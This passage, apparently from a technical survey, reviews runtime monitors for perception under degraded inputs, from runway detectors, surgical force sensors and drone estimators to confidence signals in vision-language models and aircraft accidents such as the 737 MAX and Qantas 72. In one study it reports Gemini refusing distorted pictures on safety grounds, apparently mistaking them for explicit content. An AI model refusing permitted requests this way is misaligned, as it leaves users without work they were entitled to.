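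Both monitors failed on medium frosted blur. The input check rejected 19.4% of the blurred pictures and 19.1% of the clean ones, although the blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have left a hazard of about 31%, slightly lower than with either monitor.

On clean pictures, the output monitor had almost the same safety gain as the input check (4.0% against 4.1%) while reducing availability less than half as much. The detector was wrong on about 38% of the pictures the output monitor rejected, nearly twice its overall error rate. It was wrong on 21% of those the input check rejected, about what random rejection would give. Brightness and edges contain little information about which clean pictures the detector will get wrong.

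Dario and colleagues recommend running the input check first, then running the output monitor on the pictures that pass. Combining both with a check of the aircraft's position and attitude caught about half of the errors on clean pictures. However, the three checks together rejected 41% of the pictures, and selective risk (the error rate on accepted pictures) fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability from rejecting so many pictures too great for a safety-critical system.

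### Checking the answer against the runway's shape

A landing system can also use the known dimensions of the runway to check a network's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on the same collection of runway pictures to locate the runway's four corners and give a margin of error for each. Because the network could be confidently wrong on unfamiliar pictures, the system also finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, and raises an alarm if the remaining mismatch is too large.

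The test moved the far end of the runway by 184 m in the network's answers, which made the mismatch clearly larger than in normal cases. The error was artificial and added to the answers, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle a corrupted picture. The alarm depends partly on the network's confidence, because the system measures the mismatch relative to the margins of error the network reports. If those margins are too wide, a fault can pass unnoticed.

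As with the altimeters, some faults leave no mismatch, because certain combinations of errors in just two corners look exactly like a different aircraft position. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate a protection level, a limit on the position error that holds with a chosen probability even if the system has missed a fault. When the limit exceeds the largest tolerable error, the system marks itself as unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. The calculation requires a list of possible faults and their probabilities. If the list allowed arbitrary errors in all four corners at once, the limit would be infinite.

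### A force sensor with missing channels

A model's own uncertainty estimates can work well when the system already knows which inputs are missing. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing*, studied a sensor that measures how hard a surgical instrument presses on tissue. The sensor has eight channels in four optical fibres, and each broken fibre disables two channels. A network converts the readings into a force along three axes and predicts the likely size of its error on each axis.

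Training did include lost channels. Sun and colleagues trained the network on complete readings and on copies with up to seven channels removed. They also gave it a mask, a list of which channels were missing. For an error *e* and a predicted standard deviation *σ*, the part of the training penalty that teaches uncertainty is

½(log *σ*² + *e*²/*σ*²)

If the errors for a given set of missing channels are typically 0.05 newtons, the average penalty is lowest when *σ* is also 0.05. The network can therefore learn how much accuracy it loses with each set.

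Sun and colleagues tested their method with every possible combination of lost channels. The correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.738 with all channels working and 0.815 with four missing. They also compared the method with an ensemble of five networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network 30 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The table gives rank correlations, which are lower than the figures above.

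| Source of the uncertainty | All channels working | Four channels lost | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.57 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 0.63 | 5 |
| Predicted error | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1 |

The correlations differ only modestly, and the ensemble was almost as good at choosing which predictions to keep. The main advantage of the predicted error is that it needs only one run of one network, which matters for a robot that must react quickly.

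With four channels lost, about 88% of force estimates were within 0.02 newtons of the truth. Keeping only the 69% with the lowest predicted error raised this to 98.5%. About two-thirds of the rejected estimates were also within that margin, so the filtering improved safety but caused many unnecessary interruptions. The thresholds would also need recalibration for each new sensor.

Without training on lost channels, the average force error with four channels missing was about ten times as large (0.132 newtons instead of 0.013). Sun and colleagues did not test the predicted error without that training or without the mask, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

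The mask also makes the task easier than it would be with many real faults. A channel that reports a plausible but wrong value would count as healthy. When Sun and colleagues added an offset of 0.1 standardised units to the readings, with four channels missing, the force error rose from 0.013 to 0.031 newtons. They don't report whether the predicted error rose too.

Sun and colleagues also tried the sensor in a live pig and broke the fibre connections during the experiment. The predicted error rose only slightly when two channels failed, but it crossed the warning threshold when four had failed and the stop threshold when six had. This shows that the alarm responds to physical breaks, although the researchers give no figures for the force error in the animal.

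### Monitoring the health of a camera

Cameras rarely come with a list of what is wrong with them. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a separate network to diagnose problems from a single picture, for use in driver-assistance systems. It estimates the severity *s* of 12 kinds of degradation, such as fog, glare and a blocked lens, each from 0 to 1. A health score *H* combines them:

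*H* = (1 − *s*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *s*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (1 − *s*₁₂)^*w*₁₂

A larger weight *w* indicates a more dangerous degradation. A half-severity lens blockage alone lowers the score to 0.28, while half-severity image compression lowers it to 0.59. Multiplying the terms prevents one serious problem from being averaged out.

Aher gradually degraded driving images and recorded when the health score fell below 0.8 and when a standard object detector lost 20% of its accuracy. The detector lost that much accuracy under seven of the 12 kinds of degradation. In those seven, the health score fell below 0.8 before the detector lost that much accuracy, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. The detector's average confidence tracked its accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but gave no early warning.

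The early warning depends heavily on the choice of threshold. If the network estimated severity perfectly, the score would fall below 0.8 at a severity of 0.11 to 0.25 for every kind of degradation, whether or not the detector was performing poorly. The monitor raised a warning for all 12 kinds, including the five for which the detector never reached the failure point. A stricter threshold on confidence might also have given an earlier warning, but with more false alarms.

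By the monitor's own definition, the warning with the longest lead, 0.9 for image compression, was a false alarm. Severity can't exceed 1, so the warning must have come at a severity of 0.1 or lower, where the correct health score would be at least 0.92. For defocus blur, the correlation between health and detector accuracy was −0.91, because accuracy did not fall steadily as the blur increased.

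Aher trained the monitor only on synthetic degradation, but it recognised fog, rain and snow in real photographs with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. The photographs had no measured health values, so this test could not show whether the monitor's scores were right.

### Signs of corruption in a detector's features

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that reads a detector's features at several layers. They trained a small additional network to give similar codes to different pictures degraded in the same way, and different codes to pictures degraded in different ways. The monitor's score is the distance between a new picture's code and the average code of clean pictures.

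They measured how well several scores separated clean pictures from degraded ones. This AUROC is therefore about corrupted inputs, not wrong answers.

| Score | Mildest degradation | Most severe degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean pictures | 0.886 | 0.971 |
| Activation histograms | 0.644 | 0.862 |
| Detector confidence | 0.529 | 0.777 |

Activation histograms, a simpler monitor, use features from the same detector as the distance score in the table. Their results suggest that a detector's features retain signs of corruption even without special training, and that such training makes those signs much easier to identify. The comparison with confidence scores is less exact because those scores came from a different detector.

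Becker and colleagues describe their score as a warning about imaging conditions and don't claim that it predicts failures. They also point out that when images are severely degraded, the detector may find no objects, which leaves no confidence score to judge. This may have happened with the noisy runway pictures.

Natural weather was harder to recognise than synthetic corruption. On one collection of real driving scenes, the AUROC was 0.69 for heavy snow, 0.77 for dense fog and 0.79 for heavy rain. Adding synthetic weather to the training data raised these scores to 0.72, 0.82 and 0.87.

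### When a drone loses track of its position

Many robots estimate their position and speed by combining an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, with a camera, a radar or a lidar (a laser scanner). The estimator may report a margin of error, usually as a covariance. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026), in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, explain why that margin is often too small. Engineers tune the assumed sensor noise to make the robot fly well, so the values may not match the real noise. The estimator can also absorb a disturbance into its estimate of the inertial sensor's bias, which makes its calculations look consistent even though the position is wrong. In one flight with a camera-based estimator, the error went well beyond three standard deviations on two of the three axes.

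Lanegger and colleagues used the estimated speed to look for failures. When the inertial sensor and the other sensor disagree, the estimate tends to jump back and forth, whereas ordinary flight mostly produces slower changes. Their test raises an alarm when the share of high-frequency variation in the last second of speed estimates exceeds a threshold.

The test used 23 minutes of outdoor flight with three estimators running at once. If two agreed on the speed and the third differed by more than 0.2 m/s, the third was labelled as faulty. Cases with several failing estimators were labelled by hand.

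| Sensor used with the inertial sensor | Share of failures detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 58% | 84% |
| Camera | 60% | 71% |
| Radar | 51% | 61% |

These figures are for settings chosen to work best on the same labelled data. Settings based on healthy flight alone gave similar results for lidar but detected only 45% of the camera failures. The labels are also imperfect, because two estimators can agree on a wrong speed.

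The test misses slow drift, which produces no jumps and can also go unnoticed in an ordinary residual test. It may also miss a sensor that stops sending data, but this is less serious because a simple check for missing data can find it. On a separate flight with accurate reference positions, the test classified 85% of the data correctly. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how much of the data was faulty. In the outdoor flights, for example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 92% of the time.

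### What a robot can do without its vision

An alarm helps only if the robot can respond safely. Landing immediately is a poor response for a drone above a busy road. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller that prepares for a loss of vision.

At every step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the vision system. It must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without vision. For a drone, this might be any position on the ground away from the road. Both plans begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the robot can continue with the fallback plan.

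Planning a fallback in advance changes how the robot behaves even when nothing is wrong. In a simulation, a drone that did this slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a fallback plan that reached the other side. A second drone, which planned its fallback only after losing vision, came down in the unsafe area. Sinha and colleagues gave the controller a perfect alarm in this test, so the result shows the value of planning ahead but not whether a real monitor would react in time.

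They addressed the alarm separately, with a method based on conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds from past examples:

1. Run the robot in the expected conditions and record its true state.
2. In each run, find the first moment when the vision system's error exceeds a set tolerance, and record the monitor's anomaly score at that moment.
3. Set the alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share *δ* of those scores would fail to trigger it.

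If the robot later works in the same conditions, the probability of missing a fault is at most *δ* + 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of recorded faults. The guarantee holds even if the anomaly score is poor, but a poor score will cause many false alarms. Limiting this probability to 10% requires at least nine recorded faults, and limiting it to 1% requires at least 99. If conditions change, the limit rises by the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is usually unknown.

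Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained its vision network on 40,000 pictures from clear mornings, but rain or snow could set in during a test run. The anomaly score came from an input check using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder had learned from the same clear pictures, so bad weather made its reconstructions worse. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

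The experiment used 100 runs to set the threshold and 900 to test it. With the risk limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. When the runs in which it had stopped were replayed without the fallback, over 80% ended in failure. The rest of the stops were unnecessary, because a vision error can exceed the tolerance without sending the aircraft off the runway. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends this kind of comparison because it measures the monitor's effect on the whole system.

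The design assumes that the remaining measurements are always accurate. In the taxiing test, the aircraft always knew its true speed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns that a shared sensing fault can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the fallback. A fault that affected both the camera and the speed sensor might prevent the alarm and also keep the aircraft from stopping as planned.

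*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a later attempt to correct the vision system's output so that the vehicle could keep driving. The tests covered 54 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but in only nine with the learned perception system. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those scenarios safe and caused no new failures.

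For each perception output, the correction relies on a set of possible true states built from earlier data. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was sometimes outside that set. Stopping depends less on knowing what kind of error has occurred, but it leaves the task unfinished. Sinha and colleagues' controller cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, even if the rain stops.

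## Experiments on language and vision-language models

Language models and vision-language models can express doubt in words, which a runway detector or a force sensor cannot. A user can ask for a confidence figure or look for hedging, such as "I can't tell from this picture". Anyone with access to the model's internals can also read its token probabilities or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's activations, such as whether the answer will be wrong.

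### Two signals from the same answers

Ferdous compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers from two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model identified the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous tested the photographs clean and at three severities of each of six kinds of degradation common in phone pictures: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and reduced resolution. This gave 19 conditions per model and 3,800 answers in total.

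Qwen2-VL-2B got at least 87% of the pictures right in every condition except severe low light. That left few mistakes to detect, with two or fewer in 11 of the 19 conditions. The table shows the other eight.

| Condition | Mistakes in about 100 answers | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, medium | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Glare, severe | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
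| Compression, severe | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur, severe | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Lost resolution, medium | 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Lost resolution, severe | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, medium | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Low light, severe | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability was much better at picking out mistakes in the first seven rows. But it did little better than chance in the last row, which contains more than half of the mistakes the model made in the experiment.

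In severe low light, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, but mean token probability fell by only 0.057 and mean stated confidence by 0.029, so a threshold set on clean images would have accepted most of the wrong answers. SmolVLM's token probability was also a poor guide to errors in this condition, with an AUROC of 0.54. Its mean fell only from 0.94 to 0.84, while accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42. Ferdous recommends using token probability for mild and moderate degradation, and checking image quality separately before the image reaches the model.

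The samples are small, and some AUROCs depend on a single mistake. On clean pictures, token probability had an AUROC of 0.92 because the one wrong answer scored lower than about 92% of the right answers. The 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97 understates the uncertainty, because Ferdous calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same 100 answers, which doesn't account for how a different mistake might have scored. Stated confidence had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 under mild compression, also based on one mistake.

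The prompt may also partly explain the near-constant stated confidence. Ferdous tried three prompts on five pictures each, and only one prompt got Qwen2-VL-2B to give both an answer and a number. That prompt included a sample reply with a confidence of 85. SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of 15 attempts, so Ferdous could measure only its token probability. The AUROC of token probability for SmolVLM ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several of the intervals included chance.

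### Recalibration that made things worse

Ferdous also tried to correct the stated confidence with temperature scaling, fitted on clean pictures. On those pictures the model was right 99% of the time but typically stated 90% confidence, so it was slightly underconfident. The best temperature was 0.5, which doubles the log-odds of each stated confidence and so turns 90% into 98.8%. This reduced the calibration error on clean pictures from 0.090 to 0.002.

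The same formula raises the model's average confidence on the darkest pictures from 87% to about 98%. Calibration error on those pictures rose from 0.650 to 0.756. It also rose under severe glare, motion blur and loss of resolution, and under medium low light. The model had been underconfident on clean pictures, so the correction raised its confidence, even on pictures it could hardly recognize.

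### Stated confidence and refusals in proprietary models

Companies often keep their models' weights private, which may leave outside users with only the text the models produce. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested stated confidence in three such models: GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. All three date from 2023 or early 2024, so they are far behind current models. The test had 36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 on counting objects. Each question came with a clean picture and 15 corrupted versions of it, with noise, blur or compression at five severities. The researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

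On the easy questions, every model's average stated confidence was higher than its accuracy at every severity. As the corruption increased, accuracy declined slightly while confidence stayed fairly stable. On the hard questions, the gap widened more clearly, and calibration error rose with severity for every model and every type of corruption. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After some noise was added, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

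Models sometimes became less confident when their inputs were corrupted. As a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was increasingly blurred, Claude 3 Opus went from naming the correct bridge to naming a lake in Italy, and its confidence fell, though never below 60%.

Each answer in a set of 29 or 36 changes accuracy by about three percentage points, so the trends are more reliable than any single figure. Borszukovszki and colleagues measured only calibration, so their results don't show whether wrong answers had lower confidence than right ones.

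The models could refuse to answer, and the analysis left refusals out of both accuracy and confidence. GPT-4 Vision refused blurred pictures much more often than the other two and had the lowest calibration error on them. In effect, it was using selective prediction without a threshold. Refusals can't explain all of its better calibration, because the three models refused noisy pictures at similar rates and GPT-4 Vision was still better calibrated on those. A refusal doesn't always mean that a model has recognised the corruption. Gemini refused eight times on safety grounds, most likely because it mistook a distorted picture for explicit content.

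### Corrupted text, pictures and sound

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and corrupted more than one source of information at once. The 14 models accept text, pictures or video, and sound. The test had 273 multiple-choice questions. The corruptions damaged each source without removing it, for instance by dropping words, adding noise to the pictures or muting part of the sound.

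The study also reports confidence for four of the models, which rated it as low, medium or high. The table shows the share of wrong answers that came with high confidence. The last two columns combine that share with each model's accuracy to give the number of high-confidence wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Model | Share, clean | Share, text and pictures corrupted | Share, all three corrupted | Per 100 questions, clean | Per 100 questions, all three corrupted |
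|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5% | 23.2% | 28.0% | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.8% | 25.4% | 29.2% | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 18.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 23.4% | 31.0% | 35.2% | 6.0 | 12.9 |

Corruption caused more mistakes and made each mistake more likely to come with high confidence, so the number of confidently wrong answers multiplied by two to four. Under the worst corruption, withholding every answer given with low or medium confidence would still have caught about two-thirds of the mistakes, but Kang and colleagues don't report how many right answers this would also have withheld.

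People who reviewed a sample of questions with all three sources corrupted found that the original answer was no longer defensible in about 15% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 96.7% on clean questions to 76.2% on the corrupted ones. On questions whose original answer still held, corruption lowered the models' accuracy by 15.5 percentage points and people's by only 4.6, so most of the models' loss was avoidable.

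When the pictures were very noisy, all 14 models scored 0.5 to 3.6 points lower with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. This may be because the models rely more on the picture when the text is obviously damaged, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Corruption also made the models' failures overlap more. Kang and colleagues measured this for each pair of models by dividing the number of questions that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.17 on clean questions, between 0.28 and 0.36 with one source corrupted, and 0.49 with all three corrupted. In that last condition, at least ten of the 14 models failed on the same 122 questions.

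Overlap in errors grows somewhat whenever models make more mistakes. The average error rate is about 26% on clean questions and 35% with all three sources corrupted. If two models failed independently, their overlap would rise from about 0.15 to 0.21 between those rates. The observed rise is much larger. Part of it probably comes from questions that the corruption made unanswerable. Whatever the cause, agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a right answer when both receive the same corrupted input.

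The clean figures contain a mistake. The study reports that all 14 models together failed on 95 clean questions, but the weakest model's accuracy of 64.2% implies about 98 failures by itself. The comparison between one corrupted source and three doesn't depend on that figure.

### Documents that contain false information

A false document may have no visible signs of corruption. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026), three open models answered 3,000 questions with no supporting passage, with a true passage, and with a passage that another language model had rewritten to include plausible false information. Each model answered every question 15 times under each condition.

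True passages made the answers more accurate, and false ones made many of them consistently wrong. Zhou and colleagues then selected the questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a false one. On these questions, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, although a useful signal would have shown more uncertainty when the passage contradicted what the model knew.

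Their measure uses the *K* largest raw scores, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, that a model computes for the next token:

uncertainty = *K* / Σ(*a*ₖ + 1)

Larger scores mean lower uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. Without a passage, the top raw score was 30.6, for "Joe". When the prompt contained a false claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the top score was 45.3, for the start of "Oliver". Using the five scores printed for each case, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.045 without the claim and 0.033 with it, so the model was more certain of the invented name.

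The uncertainty comparison averages over the most confident tokens in each answer, so it could miss uncertainty about one decisive word. But there is also reason to expect low uncertainty, because copying a name from a passage is easy. A model's high confidence can be justified as a measure of how accurately it copied the answer, even if the passage is false.

Asking the question again without the passage would give a second answer to compare with the first. For the questions Zhou and colleagues picked out, the two answers would usually differ, which would reveal the conflict between the passage and the model's memory. But the answers also differ when a true passage corrects a mistake in the model's memory, so the comparison can show that something is wrong but not which source to believe. It also can't help if the model never knew the answer.

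Zhou and colleagues also tested whether probes could recognise wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models. The probe used activations averaged over selected tokens in the answer.

| Questions | Token probability | Model's judgement of its own answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

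The probe did clearly better than token probability on common misconceptions and mathematics, but hardly better on trivia. Zhou and colleagues meant this test for models that rely on their own knowledge, and they report no results for probes with misleading passages. The table therefore doesn't show that a probe would catch an answer copied from a false document.

### Detecting a wrong step in a calculation

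Researchers can also use probes to look for the corruption itself. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested four language models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. The conversation already contained an answer to an earlier step, and in the corrupted version that answer was wrong, for instance one too high or ten times too large. They tested one of the models both with and without its reasoning mode.

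In every case, a probe could tell corrupted conversations from clean ones (AUROC above 0.98). The same probe predicted no better than chance whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The models' text was even less informative. Without reasoning mode, none of the four models hedged in any of its 258 replies. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave the highest or lowest value, and answers with the highest score were wrong about as often as answers with the lowest.

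Goel and colleagues conclude that the models have encoded the corruption without saying so. Two details make this less certain.

The probes may have recognised unusual numbers rather than a contradiction. A probe on the model's representation, averaged over the whole prompt, reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0. No layer had yet combined information from different tokens, so the probe could use only which tokens the prompt contained. An input check without access to the model might have done as well. Probes trained on four types of error still detected a fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but this does not rule out the explanation, because a new type of error can also produce unusual numbers.

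The other is the definition of failure. Goel and colleagues count a failure only if the model solves the clean version of a problem and misses the corrupted one, so a problem that it misses both times doesn't count. Each condition had 86 problems, and without reasoning mode the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean ones. Qwen3-4B solved 25 clean problems and 24 corrupted ones, which leaves very few failures to predict. A probe that was good at recognising wrong answers in general could still have scored little better than chance.

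The experiment also tried three responses to an alarm. The figures below are for 65 corrupted problems given to Qwen2.5-3B.

| Response to the alarm | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the earlier step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four continuations and keep the one the probe finds least suspicious | 4 | 1 |

An almost perfect alarm therefore helped little. Redoing a step is useful only if the new answer is better, and these models were often wrong even on clean problems. Sampling several continuations was safer but took about ten times as much computation.

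### Predicting which damaged questions will fail

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), probes predicted failure moderately well, with an AUROC between 0.749 and 0.797 for five models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The probes read the activations after the first layer, before the model had generated anything. The questions tested science, common sense and reading comprehension. Garg and Beck damaged 10% to 100% of the text by deleting words, replacing them with words like "the" and "of", scrambling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. They left the answer choices, or the answer within the passage, intact.

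If a system flagged the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk, 58% to 77% of the flagged questions would be failures. The flags would catch only 16% to 33% of all failures, so the probe is more useful for choosing which questions to check further than for guaranteeing safety.

Three differences help explain why these probes predicted failure when those of Goel and colleagues did not.

- **Severity.** Garg and Beck pooled questions with light and heavy damage, so a probe could do well just by recognising heavy damage. Suppose models fail on 20% of lightly damaged questions and 60% of heavily damaged ones, with equal numbers of each. A score that reflects only the amount of damage then has an AUROC of 0.71. Goel and colleagues' corrupted conversations each began with a single wrong answer, so severity varied much less.
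- **Difficulty.** Garg and Beck counted every wrong answer as a failure, including answers to questions the model would have missed anyway. Their probe could gain by recognising hard questions, while the definition in the arithmetic study removed that advantage.
- **Kind of corruption.** Deleted and scrambled words are visible damage, and the outcome depends partly on how much useful text remains. A wrong intermediate answer can look perfectly normal.

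In both studies, corruption was easier to detect than failure. In Garg and Beck's tests, probes distinguished corrupted from clean questions with an AUROC of about 0.96 or higher.

Garg and Beck controlled for the severity of the corruption in small models they had trained to continue number sequences. They compared each model's activations on a corrupted sequence with its activations on the clean original. The similarity predicted success with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.95, even among sequences with the same amount of corruption. Like a residual, this method compares the corrupted input with a second source. But a deployed system rarely has a clean copy of its input, and if it had one, it could use that copy instead.

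### The case for self-reports

Stated confidence and refusals are practical because they need no access to the model's weights and a reply can explain the problem. An operator can learn what to fix from a reply such as "The photograph is too dark", but not from a low token probability. Ferdous's multiple-choice format did not allow such replies, so the experiment may understate what the models could have reported about the dark pictures.

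Self-reports also did better in some tests than their averages suggest. On the darkest food photographs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.80, which excludes chance. The interval for token probability, 0.48 to 0.75, includes chance, but the two intervals overlap too much to show that stated confidence was better. On mathematics questions, Gemma3-12B's judgement of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for token probability and 0.79 for the averaged probe. Borszukovszki and colleagues cite earlier research in which stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling.

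None of these experiments trained a model to report that its input was corrupted, so they don't show how good self-reports could become. Garg and Beck trained a small model on corrupted number sequences, but only to continue them correctly. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. Afterwards, it fell that far only when 90% were corrupted, and accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed. Such training can prevent failures, but an operator who sees only the answers may not learn that the data source is deteriorating.

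Similar training data could teach a model to report damage. Each damaged input would need a description of the damage and a label for whether the question was still answerable, like the judgements Kang and colleagues collected from people. Even with this training, a model given a well-written false passage could at most report that the passage contradicts something else it has learned.

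## Failures recorded in aircraft, spacecraft and cars

Accident investigators work backwards from the damage, so they sometimes find faults that nobody had planned for and that experiments would therefore not have tested. The aircraft and spacecraft discussed here ran conventional software that reported no learned confidence, so their failures are evidence about the alternatives, such as comparing sensors. Only the last case, Tesla's driver-assistance software, involves a learned system.

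| Case | Problem with the input | Check available | What the check did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One sensor read far too high | A second sensor | Nothing, because the software did not compare the two |
| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | One of three units sent brief false values | Comparison of all three | Stopped one false value but not the next |
| XL Airways Germany flight 888T, 2008 | Two of three sensors froze | Comparison of all three | Did not expose the frozen sensors, which agreed |
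| Schiaparelli Mars lander, 2016 | A rotation sensor hit its upper limit | Comparison of radar with estimated motion | Found a mismatch, which the software then overrode |
| Hakuto-R Moon lander, 2023 | None: the altimeter was right | Comparison of altimeter with estimated height | Rejected the correct reading |
| Tesla driver assistance, under investigation | Glare, fog or dust in front of cameras | A detector for poor visibility | Missed the problem or warned too late |

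The three aircraft cases involve the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Small vanes on the outside of the fuselage measure the angle.

### One sensor and no comparison

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

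On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. In their final report (2019), Indonesia's accident investigators attributed the error to a bad calibration during an earlier repair. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were about to stall, repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it back up. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

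On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees while the right sensor read about 15. MCAS again relied on the faulty sensor, and 157 people died. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical problem for the false reading, while American investigators thought a bird had hit the sensor. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the fault in either case.

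The 737 MAX was designed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software mistake made the warning work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air's aircraft did not have.

The redesigned MCAS, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. There is no need to identify which sensor is wrong, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

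### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

The Airbus A330 has three units that process readings such as airspeed and angle of attack and send them to the flight control computers. On 7 October 2008, while Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia, one of its three units began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down so sharply that almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. The accident injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes it in *In-flight upset* (2011).

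The unit's processor had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. The resulting data was plausible but false. The unit's built-in tests detected a problem with its motion data and marked nearly all of that data as invalid, but the unit sent the false angles of attack marked as valid. Its range check ran too early in the processing to catch these spikes, and most of them would have passed a later check anyway.

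The flight control computers also checked the three angles of attack themselves, comparing each with the middle value 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected all air data from the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. To guard against shorter disturbances, they also ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value.

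In normal flight the computers used the average of sensors 1 and 2, although the middle value of all three would have excluded a single bad reading. Airbus chose the average because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be wrong too. Guarding against this common-mode fault left the aircraft more exposed to a fault in one unit.

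The weak point came at the end of the 1.2 seconds. The computers accepted the next reading without first comparing it with the middle value, and without their usual limit on how fast the angle could change. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2° | about 2° | 2.3° |
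| 0 to 1.2 seconds | A spike lasting less than 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, a second spike | 2.3° | 26° |
| From about 1.6 seconds | Normal again | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The 26° is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. At that angle, two protections against stalling activated together and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. The limit on sudden changes then made things worse by applying again after the second spike, which kept the false angle from dropping back at once.

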